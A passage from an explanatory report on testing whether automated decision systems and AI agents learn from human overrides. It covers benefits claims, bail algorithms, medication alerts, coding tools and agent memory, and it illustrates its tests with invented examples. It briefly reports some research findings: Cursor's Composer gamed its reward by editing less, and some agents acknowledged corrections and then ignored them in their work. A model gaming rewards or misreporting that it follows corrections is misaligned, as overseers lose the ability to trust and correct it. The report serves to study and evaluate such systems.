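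| Al Wahsh and colleagues, hospital | No figures from after the redesign | No | No |

The platform studies provide the strongest causal evidence, but as far as the researchers measured, each person's feedback changed only that person's recommendations. The hospital repairs changed what all clinicians saw, but people made those changes by rewriting rules. An override at the benefits agency is likewise supposed to affect other claimants. Neither group of studies shows how far a model retrained on reviewers' overrides would apply them to other people's cases.

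## How do the tests work for language models and agents?

A language model can follow a correction for the rest of a conversation and then repeat the mistake in the next one. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its system with an *agent*, a language model that can look up records and take actions such as approving a payment. A reviewer tells the agent that last summer's wages are a poor guide to a seasonal worker's winter income, and the agent then recommends paying the worker's claim. The correction hasn't changed the model's weights. It affects later replies only because the model rereads the whole conversation before each one, and the next claim starts a new conversation that doesn't include the correction.

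### Where a correction can live

A correction can affect later claims if something carries it into the new conversation or if further training builds it into the weights, and each possibility has its own test.

| Where the correction is | Test |
|---|---|
| The current conversation | Give the agent a similar claim in a new session. If the correction was only in the conversation, the agent will decide as it did before. |
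| Stored memory (notes the agent keeps between sessions) | Start new sessions with the memory entry and without it. |
| A prompt or instruction file | Remove the line that states the correction and run the same claims again. |
| A retrieval database (documents the agent searches) | Remove the document, rebuild the search index and run the claims again. Check the log to see whether the agent had been finding the document. |
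| The model's weights | Run the old and new weights with the same prompt and an empty memory. To show that the corrections caused a difference, also train a version without them. |

If the agent returns to its old decisions after a tester deletes a memory entry, the entry was probably responsible for the change. If it doesn't, a copy of the correction may remain elsewhere. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a record from a retrieval database doesn't remove the information from the model's weights or delete other copies. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a memory system that merges duplicate notes and writes new ones based on groups of related notes, so a correction could remain after the entry that first recorded it is deleted. Copying the whole memory before the reviewer makes the correction and restoring that copy for the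 test is safer than deleting a single entry.

*DelegateEval* is a proposed framework for evaluating platforms that host agents, and has no results yet. Like neighbour cases, its test tasks have to be independent of the tasks that produced the feedback, so they can't be close paraphrases of them. If people do more of the work after an update, evaluators shouldn't credit the improvement to the agent. If they can't separate the agent's contribution from people's, they should report that they can't attribute the improvement.

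Testers also need to know whose cases the correction affects. A note on one claimant's file affects only that person, while a note in a shared memory could affect every seasonal worker. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) calls it particularly difficult to decide how widely a correction should apply. For example, when a user rejects a travel itinerary, the lesson might apply to that session, that user, a group of users or everyone. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that agents sometimes applied one user's valid preference too widely, to other people or to a shared decision. The agency should therefore test the correction on other claimants and through other reviewers' accounts.

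### Feedback within a single task

A model may fail to use a correction even when it is in the current conversation. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models repeated chances to fix their own wrong answers. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The questions came from nine sets: two of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and two of five-digit multiplications, one using the rules of base 16.

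When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini compared the model's attempt with the correct answer (and a worked solution, if there was one) and explained the mistake. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. Even the best models fell 15% to 25% short of this target on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Both Claude models got nearly all the ordinary multiplications right, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy on multiplications in base 16.

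To find out why errors remained, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two Claude models never solved in four of the sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the Claude models' failure to apply clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

The researchers then tested several explanations for this resistance:

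- **Confidence.** Models that gave their first answer a higher probability were no less likely to correct it.
- **Familiarity.** Accuracy after feedback showed no consistent relation to how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages on the subject.
- **Complexity.** Questions that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more resistant to feedback.
- **Unusually stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

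These results make the simple explanations unlikely for the models and questions tested, but the cause remains unknown. Repeating earlier mistakes was part of the problem, because accuracy improved when the researchers drew 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried. Even then, accuracy fell short of the target.

A model that can try ten times will also get some questions right without learning anything from the explanations, for instance by working through the options on a multiple-choice exam. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared full explanations with only telling the model that its answer was wrong. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 percentage points higher than without them. That is a large gain, but the exam has only 30 problems, so it amounts to eight more correct answers. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and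 newer ones may make better use of feedback.

### What happens without the feedback

Asking a model to revise its answer may fix the problem even if nobody says what the problem is. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured this by having each model revise the same answers twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. They tested a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) on 1,000 examples from real conversations.

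| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% | 19 points |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% | 27 points |

The withheld-feedback arm shows that the larger model could have fixed most of the problems counted in its 89% success rate without user feedback, so that rate alone overstates the effect of the feedback. This arm serves the same purpose as the agency's Q₁. It also shows that the smaller model gained more from the feedback, despite its lower success rate.

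The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. Its verdicts on real conversations agreed poorly with a human check of 63 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge also saw the complaint, so it may have favoured revisions that visibly responded to it. But a second experiment supports the general result. A model inserted known errors into good answers, and the judge agreed well with people on these (kappa of 0.81). The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

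More specific feedback helped more. In a smaller sample of the inserted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, about 66% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. A reviewer's reason for an override may therefore help an agent much more than the override alone.

The scoring method can hide the benefit. In 215 of the real conversations, only the larger model's revision with feedback had fixed the problem. When the judge compared the two revisions for overall quality, it preferred the correct one in 34% of these cases, because it tended to favour changes of style. The agency should therefore check directly whether the problem was fixed instead of asking a language model which version is better.

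Neither experiment shows uptake as defined for overrides, because the feedback did not change the models. It was in the prompt only while the model rewrote one answer, so it would not affect the reply to the next person who asked the same question.

### Learning across sessions

Testing for uptake requires a new session in which the agent has only what it kept from earlier ones. Tablan and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank's customer-service agent. The agent attempted each of the benchmark's 97 tasks four times, each time in a new conversation with a simulated customer. An attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the right state.

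In the first condition, the agent had no memory. In the second, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a note. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The agent could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents in all three conditions, so the comparison measures what memory added to document search.

With Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with the verdicts and 17.0% with the corrections. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the average from 24.8% to 39.7%. The versions had similar success rates on the first attempt, when the memory was empty, and differed more on later attempts. Claude with corrections solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. A large lead on the first attempt would have had a cause other than memory.

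The improvement didn't always last. After the version of Mistral that received corrections solved a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the version that received only verdicts.

Tablan and colleagues also report that Mistral with corrections solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Regression to the mean inflates this figure, as it did the agency's reversal rate, because the agent without memory would probably have solved a few of the 84 in another four attempts. It doesn't inflate the average success rates.

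A bigger limitation is that the agent was learning to handle the same 97 situations each time, although the simulated customers' wording varied. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about neighbour cases. The researchers argue that the agent hadn't just stored answers, because another model, Mistral, could use its notes. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it read the notes Claude had written, but it was still attempting the tasks those notes were about. All three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

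In *TellOnce*, simulated users corrected agents' working habits during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each agent had stored and tested it on new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a user's preference in 100% of rounds without memory and in 93.0% with Mem0, a general memory system. With the *TellOnce* method, which also checks the agent's work against its stored rules, it did so in 39.2%. The agent's task scores barely changed. This is good evidence that corrections can change an agent's behaviour on new tasks, although real users may give less consistent feedback than simulated ones.

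Other benchmarks cover only parts of the problem. *MemoryBench* (2025) supplies logs of simulated users' feedback across several subjects and tests how well systems learn from them. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it examined required an agent to delete something when told to. None in its main set was designed to make later sessions depend on notes the agent had written in earlier ones. An agency would need to test both, because it may have to withdraw a correction and its agent would work from notes the agent wrote itself.

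### When an agent claims to have learned

An agent with no memory may still promise to remember a correction, because that is a natural reply. Even an agent that has a memory may later find the correction and not follow it. *TellOnce* measured this gap using 29 preferences that a real user had to keep explaining to coding agents. Six models attempted 19 tasks where these preferences applied.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
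|---|---|
| No information about the user's preferences | 31.6% |
| A memory that retrieved earlier corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in the prompt | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in the prompt | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents followed nearly a third of the preferences without any information about them, so a tester who looked only at the 42.5% would overestimate the effect of the memory. When the rules were in the prompt, the agents didn't need to retrieve them, but they still broke almost half. Some acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plans, then ignored it in the finished work. All the preferences came from one user, so the exact rates may not apply to other people or other kinds of work.

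The agency should therefore record separately what the agent said, whether it retrieved the correction and what it did with the claim. Only the last is evidence that its decisions have changed. Conversely, a model trained on reviewers' overrides may decide claims differently without being able to describe any of those overrides.

### Products trained on users' choices

Some commercial coding tools learn from whether people accept their suggestions. Unlike the platform experiments, which looked only at each person's own recommendations, these tools use feedback from some users to change a model that serves others. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance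 that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people used the two models similarly, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the new model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that people would have rejected.

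Cursor later trained its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report an A/B test in which 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They give no margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which might have reduced complaints by itself.

An A/B test of this kind compares P₁ with P₀, not with Q₁, so it can't show that users' feedback caused an improvement. For example, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that people kept 20% more of the text its new Copilot model suggested and accepted suggestions at a 12% higher rate. But GitHub describes training the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories and on synthetic examples, and rewarding it for qualities such as relevance. Any of these could have caused the improvement, and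 GitHub doesn't describe training on individual acceptances.

A model can also learn to avoid rejection without doing better work. GitHub found that focusing on the acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much accepted text people kept. Cursor's Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. A benefits system that lost points for every override could similarly learn to avoid overrides by sending difficult claims to reviewers without a recommendation.

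### Varying output and unannounced updates

Because a language model's answers vary, even ten runs of the same request may not be enough to detect a change. Suppose an agent escalates a request in three of ten runs before a correction and six of ten after it. If the correction had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 37% of the time. More runs would give a precise answer only about that request, so the test needs many different requests with a few runs of each.

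The model may also change during the test. Many organisations rent a model from a vendor, which can replace it without telling them. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. If the agency tests its agent without a correction on Monday and with it on Friday, the vendor's changes could account for any difference in the agent's decisions. The agency should use a fixed version of the model if the vendor offers one, and mix the runs with and without the correction in random order over the same period, so that an update affects both. However, if the vendor trains the model on the agency's conversations, the correction may also influence the runs without it, and the comparison will then understate its effect.

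Behaviour can change for reasons other than a new model. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a staff member investigated a user's complaint about erratic results and blamed a software bug, empty responses, a usage limit and a very long conversation. The staff member said that the model itself was not drifting from day to day. Using new sessions of similar length helps to keep such problems out of a test.

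### A test for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that either approves refund requests itself or escalates them to a supervisor. The agent pays a refund for a gift-card purchase, and a supervisor reverses the payment and tells the agent to always escalate such requests. The shop wants to know whether this correction, now in the agent's memory, changes how the agent handles later customers. The example and its numbers are invented.

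1. Fix the model version, prompt, tools and documents, and keep a copy of the memory from before the correction.
2. Write 40 new gift-card requests (neighbour cases) and 40 ordinary refund requests (control cases).
3. Prepare five versions of the agent that differ only in the correction, as in the table below. One has an unrelated correction of similar length, in case any new note makes the agent more cautious.
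4. Run each request five times with each version, which makes 2,000 sessions. Mix the versions in random order, and start every session with a fresh copy of the memory and a simulated payment system.
5. Count an escalation only if the case reaches the supervisor's queue, whatever the agent tells the customer.
6. Log whether the agent retrieved the correction.

| Version of the agent (invented results) | Gift-card requests escalated | Ordinary requests escalated |
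|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20% | 10% |
| Unrelated correction in memory | 24% | 13% |
| Correction in memory | 62% | 15% |
| Correction added to memory, then deleted | 22% | 10% |
| Correction in the prompt | 88% | 14% |

The correction raised escalation of gift-card requests by 38 points compared with the unrelated note (62 − 24). Escalation of ordinary requests rose by only 2 points, so the agent had not started escalating everything. Escalation of gift-card requests fell back to 22% after the deletion, which suggests the memory entry was responsible and no other copy had much effect.

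Runs of the same request tend to turn out alike, as do claims from the same class, so the shop shouldn't treat the 200 runs per version as independent. To calculate the margin of error, it should average the five runs of each request for each version, then subtract one version's average from the other's. If the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 40/√40, or about 6.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 26 to 50.

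The retrieval log helps to explain why the memory worked less well than the prompt. Suppose the agent retrieved the correction in 70% of gift-card sessions and escalated 80% of those, but only 20% of the rest. This gives the observed rate:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Better retrieval might raise the rate to about 80%, if the sessions where the agent missed the note are otherwise similar to the ones where it found the note. Raising the rate further would require the agent to follow the correction more reliably after finding it.

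The shop should repeat all five versions a month later and whenever the vendor releases a new model, because the 20% starting rate may have changed. It also has to judge separately whether the supervisor's instruction was right, because an agent that obeyed every mistaken correction could do equally well on this test.

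## When should a system not follow an override?

A system that adopts every correction also adopts the mistaken ones. If 150 of the benefits agency's 600 monthly overrides are wrong (these figures are again invented), a system that learned from all 600 would repeat those errors on claims no reviewer sees. It would still score well on attributable uptake, which counts all reversals the overrides caused, right or wrong.

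Reviewers also contradict one another. In the earlier example, two reviewers decided the same 200 claims. One reversed 80 and the other 40, but only 25 claims were reversed by both, so they disagreed on 70. Unless the rules allow either answer, one of them was wrong on each of those 70 claims.

An override can also be right and still teach the system the wrong lesson. Suppose the system refuses an unemployment claim. A reviewer phones the farm where the claimant worked, learns that it laid the claimant off a month early, and reverses the refusal. The file the system reads doesn't include the call, so if the system learns to pay claims with similar files, it will also pay people who are still working.

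These are sound reasons for rejecting particular overrides, but an organisation can use them to dismiss any override it dislikes. During Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services rejected the tribunal's reasoning without having to persuade anyone else that the tribunal was wrong. To guard against this, an organisation needs people who neither made the overrides nor run the system to judge which ones were right.

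### How good are overrides?

The quality of overrides varies widely, even within one kind of work. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, in which pharmacists and clinicians typically checked the stated reason for an override against the patient's chart and published guidelines. They judged 63.4% to 100% of allergy alert overrides to be appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the figure was 0% in one study and 84% in another, probably in part because the studies covered different alerts and used different criteria.

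One of the studies, in intensive care, also counted cases of actual and potential harm from drugs. It found 16.5 cases per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests the judgements of appropriateness were meaningful, provided that knowing what happened to the patient didn't influence them.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges in a large American city with a risk-scoring algorithm. It measured the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again, assuming the algorithm would release as many people as the judge did. Overriding the algorithm raised this share by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

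The other 10% beat the algorithm. An override log alone would not have identified them, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and a system shouldn't learn from overrides like those.

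Managers who overruled a hiring test also tended to get worse results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. They counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. Across 445 managers, exception rates one standard deviation higher were associated with hires who stayed about 6% less time and showed no sign of being more productive. The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after green ones declined.

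In Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a human in the loop*, 292 people, mostly students, predicted how American pupils had done in a mathematics test. They could take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points but also slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04). Participants adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64% of the others, which is more worrying for anyone relying on people to catch serious mistakes.

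Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at spotting errors. They used a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later compared with the scores it should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case that the tool marked as mandatory, but they still investigated a smaller share of the cases marked by mistake (57%) than of all marked cases (66%).

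The workers probably differed from the students in large part because they had more information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, while the students saw only the profile that the model had used. The workers also had experience of deciding without a score. However, the Allegheny study tested whether workers noticed faulty inputs, which may be easier than noticing that a working model has misjudged a family.

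Some database queries were returning zeros in place of real values. The workers' overrides were a reason to fix the data, but the county would have been wrong to retrain its model on the overrides and the faulty data, even where the workers were right. A retrained model might have learned to compensate for the false zeros, then made new errors once the county repaired the queries.

### Judging overrides with a blind panel

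The agency should ask its panel to decide each claim afresh rather than judge whether the override was reasonable. Panel members would see the file as it stood at the time of the review, without the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, or the reviewer's or developer's comments on the result. Each member would decide alone before any discussion. The agency should also mix in claims on which the reviewer agreed with the system, so the panel can't assume that every claim involves an override.

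Hiding the recommendation matters because people may anchor on it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that officials in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials confirm or change the system's assessment without first recording their own judgement, which may encourage them to comply, according to the paper.

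If the reviewer learned something by phone, the panel should see that fact but not the conclusion the reviewer drew from it. The panel should mark claims where the decision depended on information the system didn't have. The agency can then analyse those claims separately, since a correct decision on one of them may be a bad example for the system.

Panels can also disagree. The raters in the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. But in Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse assessed 382 medication alerts from a Seoul emergency department, and their kappa was only 0.28 for whether the treating physician had responded appropriately. The panel eventually judged 92.4% of the responses appropriate.

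Kappa can be low even when people usually agree, if nearly all cases get the same answer. Two raters who each approve 92% of responses would agree on about 85% by chance, so a kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 89%. The disagreements still matter, because they concern the few cases where an override might be wrong. The Seoul panel couldn't judge six responses at all, which Park and colleagues attribute to the system not collecting reasons for overrides. The agency's panel should also be free to answer "can't tell".

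### When outcomes are missing

Later events, such as new tax records, can sometimes show whether an override was right, but the agency often learns nothing more about a claim it refused. If it judged reviewers only by known outcomes, it would therefore learn far less about their strict overrides than about their generous ones.

Courts have the same problem with bail, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions, first that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

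They got a much more precise answer by using the nearly random assignment of judges to defendants. Some judges release more people than others, so their cases reveal outcomes that stricter judges' cases don't. The agency could use its reviewers in the same way. Suppose three of them receive similar claims by chance:

| Reviewer (invented) | Share of claims paid | Share of paid claimants who didn't qualify |
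|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 4% |
| Middling | 70% | 12% |
| Generous | 90% | 20% |

The last column rises by 4 points for every 10 points in the middle one. If that trend continued, the last column would reach 24% for a reviewer who paid everybody, which is an estimate of the share of all claimants who didn't qualify. By that estimate, 44% of the claimants the strict reviewer refused didn't qualify, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 44 = 24, and the other 56% should have been paid.

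This estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last reviewer, where nobody has observed it. Angelova and colleagues extended their line in several ways and got similar results. One of these methods stopped at the most lenient judge and set bounds for the remaining defendants.

Hoffman and colleagues also recovered some missing outcomes by following applicants whom a manager passed over at first but who were hired there in a later month. Of these applicants, the greens stayed in the job about 14% longer, and the yellows about 12% longer, than the reds chosen ahead of them. This is decent evidence that the managers chose badly, although applicants who were hired later may differ from those who were never hired.

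The agency could thoroughly investigate a random sample of refused claims, including some that both the system and the reviewer refused, to find out whether the claimants qualified. That usually depends on existing facts. Courts don't have this option, because no investigation can establish what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Selectivity

Once the panel has judged the overrides, the agency can test whether its system learned more from the right ones. *Selectivity* is attributable uptake on overrides judged right minus attributable uptake on overrides judged wrong:

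S = A(right) − A(wrong)

Suppose the panel upholds 300 of the 400 overrides in the agency's replay set and rejects the other 100, and that none depended on information missing from the file. Overall attributable uptake is still 8 points (120 reversals with the overrides and 88 without). The table shows two ways the 120 reversals could be divided between upheld and rejected overrides.

| Claims on which the system agrees with the reviewer (invented) | 300 upheld overrides | 100 rejected overrides | All 400 |
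|---|---|---|---|
| Updated without the overrides | 66 (22%) | 22 (22%) | 88 (22%) |
| Updated with them, selective | 96 (32%) | 24 (24%) | 120 (30%) |
| Updated with them, indiscriminate | 90 (30%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (30%) |

In the selective version, uptake is 10 points on right overrides and 2 points on wrong ones, so selectivity is 8 points. In the indiscriminate version, uptake is 8 points on both, so selectivity is 0. If the panel is right, the selective version decides 43% of these claims correctly, compared with 40% for the indiscriminate version and 36% for the version without the overrides.

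The indiscriminate version still improves because most of the overrides were right. If the panel had upheld only 40% of them, taking up right and wrong overrides at the same rate would have made the system worse. Selectivity is also 0 for a system that ignores every override, so the agency has to report selectivity together with attributable uptake.

The agency needs the version without the overrides even if it compares reversal rates on right and wrong overrides. Better earnings data, for example, could help the system decide many upheld claims correctly by itself. Its reversal rate would then be higher on right overrides than on wrong ones even if the developers had never opened the log.

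Measuring selectivity takes more claims than measuring uptake, because it compares two differences and one of them uses only 100 claims. Suppose that, in the selective case, 48 upheld claims match the reviewer only with the overrides and 18 only without them, compared with 12 and 10 rejected claims. The standard error of selectivity is then about 5.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19, so the agency couldn't rule out that its system was indiscriminate. It would need about 1,400 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a selectivity of 8 points, and more after allowing for differences between training runs. Random mistakes by the panel also tend to push the estimate towards zero, because they mix right and wrong overrides in both groups.

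### Language models that give way

A language model can be too willing to accept corrections as well as too reluctant. The *Feedback Friction* experiments tested only for reluctance. Their feedback was based on the correct answers, so a model that accepted every correction could have done very well. The agents in *MemSyco-Bench* that applied one user's preference to other people were also too compliant, although the preference was valid.

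The online shop with the refund agent could test for both faults by adding a wrong correction to its experiment. The right correction, to escalate gift-card requests, raised escalation by 38 points compared with an unrelated note. The wrong one could be a note of similar length and tone that contradicts the shop's written policy, such as an instruction to refund used goods without a receipt. If this raised improper refunds by 35 points, selectivity would be only 3 points, and the agent would be obeying whatever it found in memory.

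But the shop may not want its agent to argue with supervisors. It could have the agent follow the instruction in the current case but require a second person to approve any lasting note. The shop should then test the agent and the approval step together, because an obedient agent does less harm if wrong corrections rarely reach its memory.

### Refusal and silence

When a system's later decisions don't change after an override, the developers may have considered the override and rejected it, or nobody may have read it. Attributable uptake is zero in both cases, so the agency should record which overrides its developers accepted, which they refused with a reason, and which got no response. It can then compare each group with the panel's verdicts.

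| Developers' response (invented) | Overrides | Upheld by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a reason for change | 180 | 165 (92%) |
| Refused with a reason | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| No response | 160 | 120 (75%) |

The panel upheld only a quarter of the overrides that the developers had refused, so most of the refusals were right. It upheld three-quarters of the overrides that got no response, the same share as in the whole set. The developers' silence was therefore unrelated to the quality of the overrides, so the agency can't defend it by pointing out that reviewers make mistakes.

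A system's refusal to follow an override deserves credit only if the reason is specific enough to check. "The reviewer counted a tax refund as wages" can be checked against the file, while "reviewer error" could be given for any override. The reviewer should be able to see the reason and appeal to someone outside the development team.

Some reasons for refusing an override can also be tested against later cases. If the developers refuse one because the claimant's situation was exceptional, reviewers should rarely need to make the same correction again. If they make it on 28 of the next 50 similar claims, the situation wasn't exceptional and the agency should reconsider the refusal. However, a reason can still be valid when reviewers keep making the same correction. Nurses kept dismissing the Mayo Clinic's discharge-planning reminder, but it met a regulatory requirement.

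## What records does a test need, and do current rules require them?

An agency that stores only its final decisions can't later work out what its system recommended or why a reviewer disagreed. Most tests of uptake therefore depend on records the agency makes while handling each claim. The benefits agency's figures are again invented.

### The minimum record

| Record | What the agency can't do without it |
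|---|---|
| Original input, as it stood before the review | Replay the claim. |
| System version, including rules, thresholds, prompts and memory | Check that a replay reproduces the original recommendation. |
| Provisional output | Tell an override from an agreement, so every measure that uses overrides fails. |
| Deferral score, and the threshold on that day | Compare claims on either side of the cutoff, or tell whether more deferrals came from a new rule or from different claims. |
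| Reviewer, and how the agency assigned the work | Compare strict reviewers with lenient ones. |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Calculate the reversal rate (which needs the decision), or choose neighbour cases and spot overrides that relied on a fact missing from the file (which need the reason). |
| What the developers did with the override | Distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. |
| Version in which any change shipped | Measure delay, or know which release to examine for a change in decisions. |

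Casework software can store most of these records when the reviewer closes the claim. The developers have to add their response and the version number later, so each override needs an ID number that also appears in their records. The agency also needs the input, version and output for a sample of claims that the system decided alone, because most neighbour and control cases come from those claims.

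A version number is of little use if nobody can still run that version. For a trained model, the agency should archive the weights and the code that prepares each claim for the model. For an agent, the agency needs to keep the prompt, the stored memory and the searchable documents, and to have continued access to the same language model.

Measuring attributable uptake by rerunning an update requires more records. The agency must keep the code, the settings, the random seeds and the training data as they stood when the update was made. It must also mark the overrides, including any copied into the payments database, so that a script can leave them out. The agency should try repeating an update soon after making it, while the developers can still find a missing file.

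### Who can run which test

| Question | Outsider | Auditor with the logs | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person's feedback change that person's later results? | Yes, with test accounts or volunteers | Sometimes, by comparing cases near the deferral cutoff | Yes |
| Do reviewers keep making the same correction? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do new versions decide the same cases differently? | Only by submitting test cases before and after an update | Only with access to the archived versions | Yes |
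| Did the overrides change decisions about other people? | No | Sometimes, by comparing reviewers or case classes | Yes, by rerunning the update without them |
| Did the system learn more from right overrides than from wrong ones? | No | Only if the developer also supplies a version made without the overrides | Yes, with an independent panel |

Outsiders could test YouTube because anyone can open an account. Filing false benefit claims to test the agency would probably be illegal, so outsiders would depend on what claimants and the agency chose to share.

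Developers can run every test, but they also have the strongest reason to report good results. It therefore makes sense for the auditor to choose the claims and the comparison in advance, and for the developer to run both versions and hand over every output.

### Bank guidance in the United States

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) in 2011. It told banks to document and analyse cases in which staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, including the reasons for the overrides and how well they performed. It described a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's performance, as "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

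The performance of overrides is a better sign than the override rate, because the rate also depends on which cases reach a person. If overrides consistently turn out better than the model's decisions, this shows that staff are using information the model lacks. To measure performance, a bank has to track what happened after each override, which also helps it judge which overrides were right.

The supervisors also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each new loan might reverse many refusals but few approvals. A model that learned from those overrides would become more lenient even if each reversal looked reasonable by itself.

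A second passage in SR 11-7 required validators, the people who check a bank's models, to have enough influence to get problems fixed. It accepted a pattern of cases in which their work had led the bank to change a model as evidence of that influence. A bank could apply the same standard to reviewers by listing the changes that resulted from their overrides. The list would be useful but not conclusive evidence of uptake, since a developer might cite an override to justify a change the developer would have made anyway.

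The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended that when a bank adjusted a model, it test the old and new versions side by side against real outcomes. This test compares the new version, P₁, with the old one, P₀. It doesn't include Q₁, the version made without the overrides, so a bank could have followed this advice and still not known its attributable uptake.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance says user feedback can improve future development, but it has no passage on overrides. It still calls for experts with the influence to bring about changes, but no longer suggests looking for actual changes as evidence of that influence.

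SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, though banks should still choose suitable controls for them. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a rule like Robodebt's income averaging might not count as a model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Banks can still analyse overrides, but this guidance no longer tells them to.

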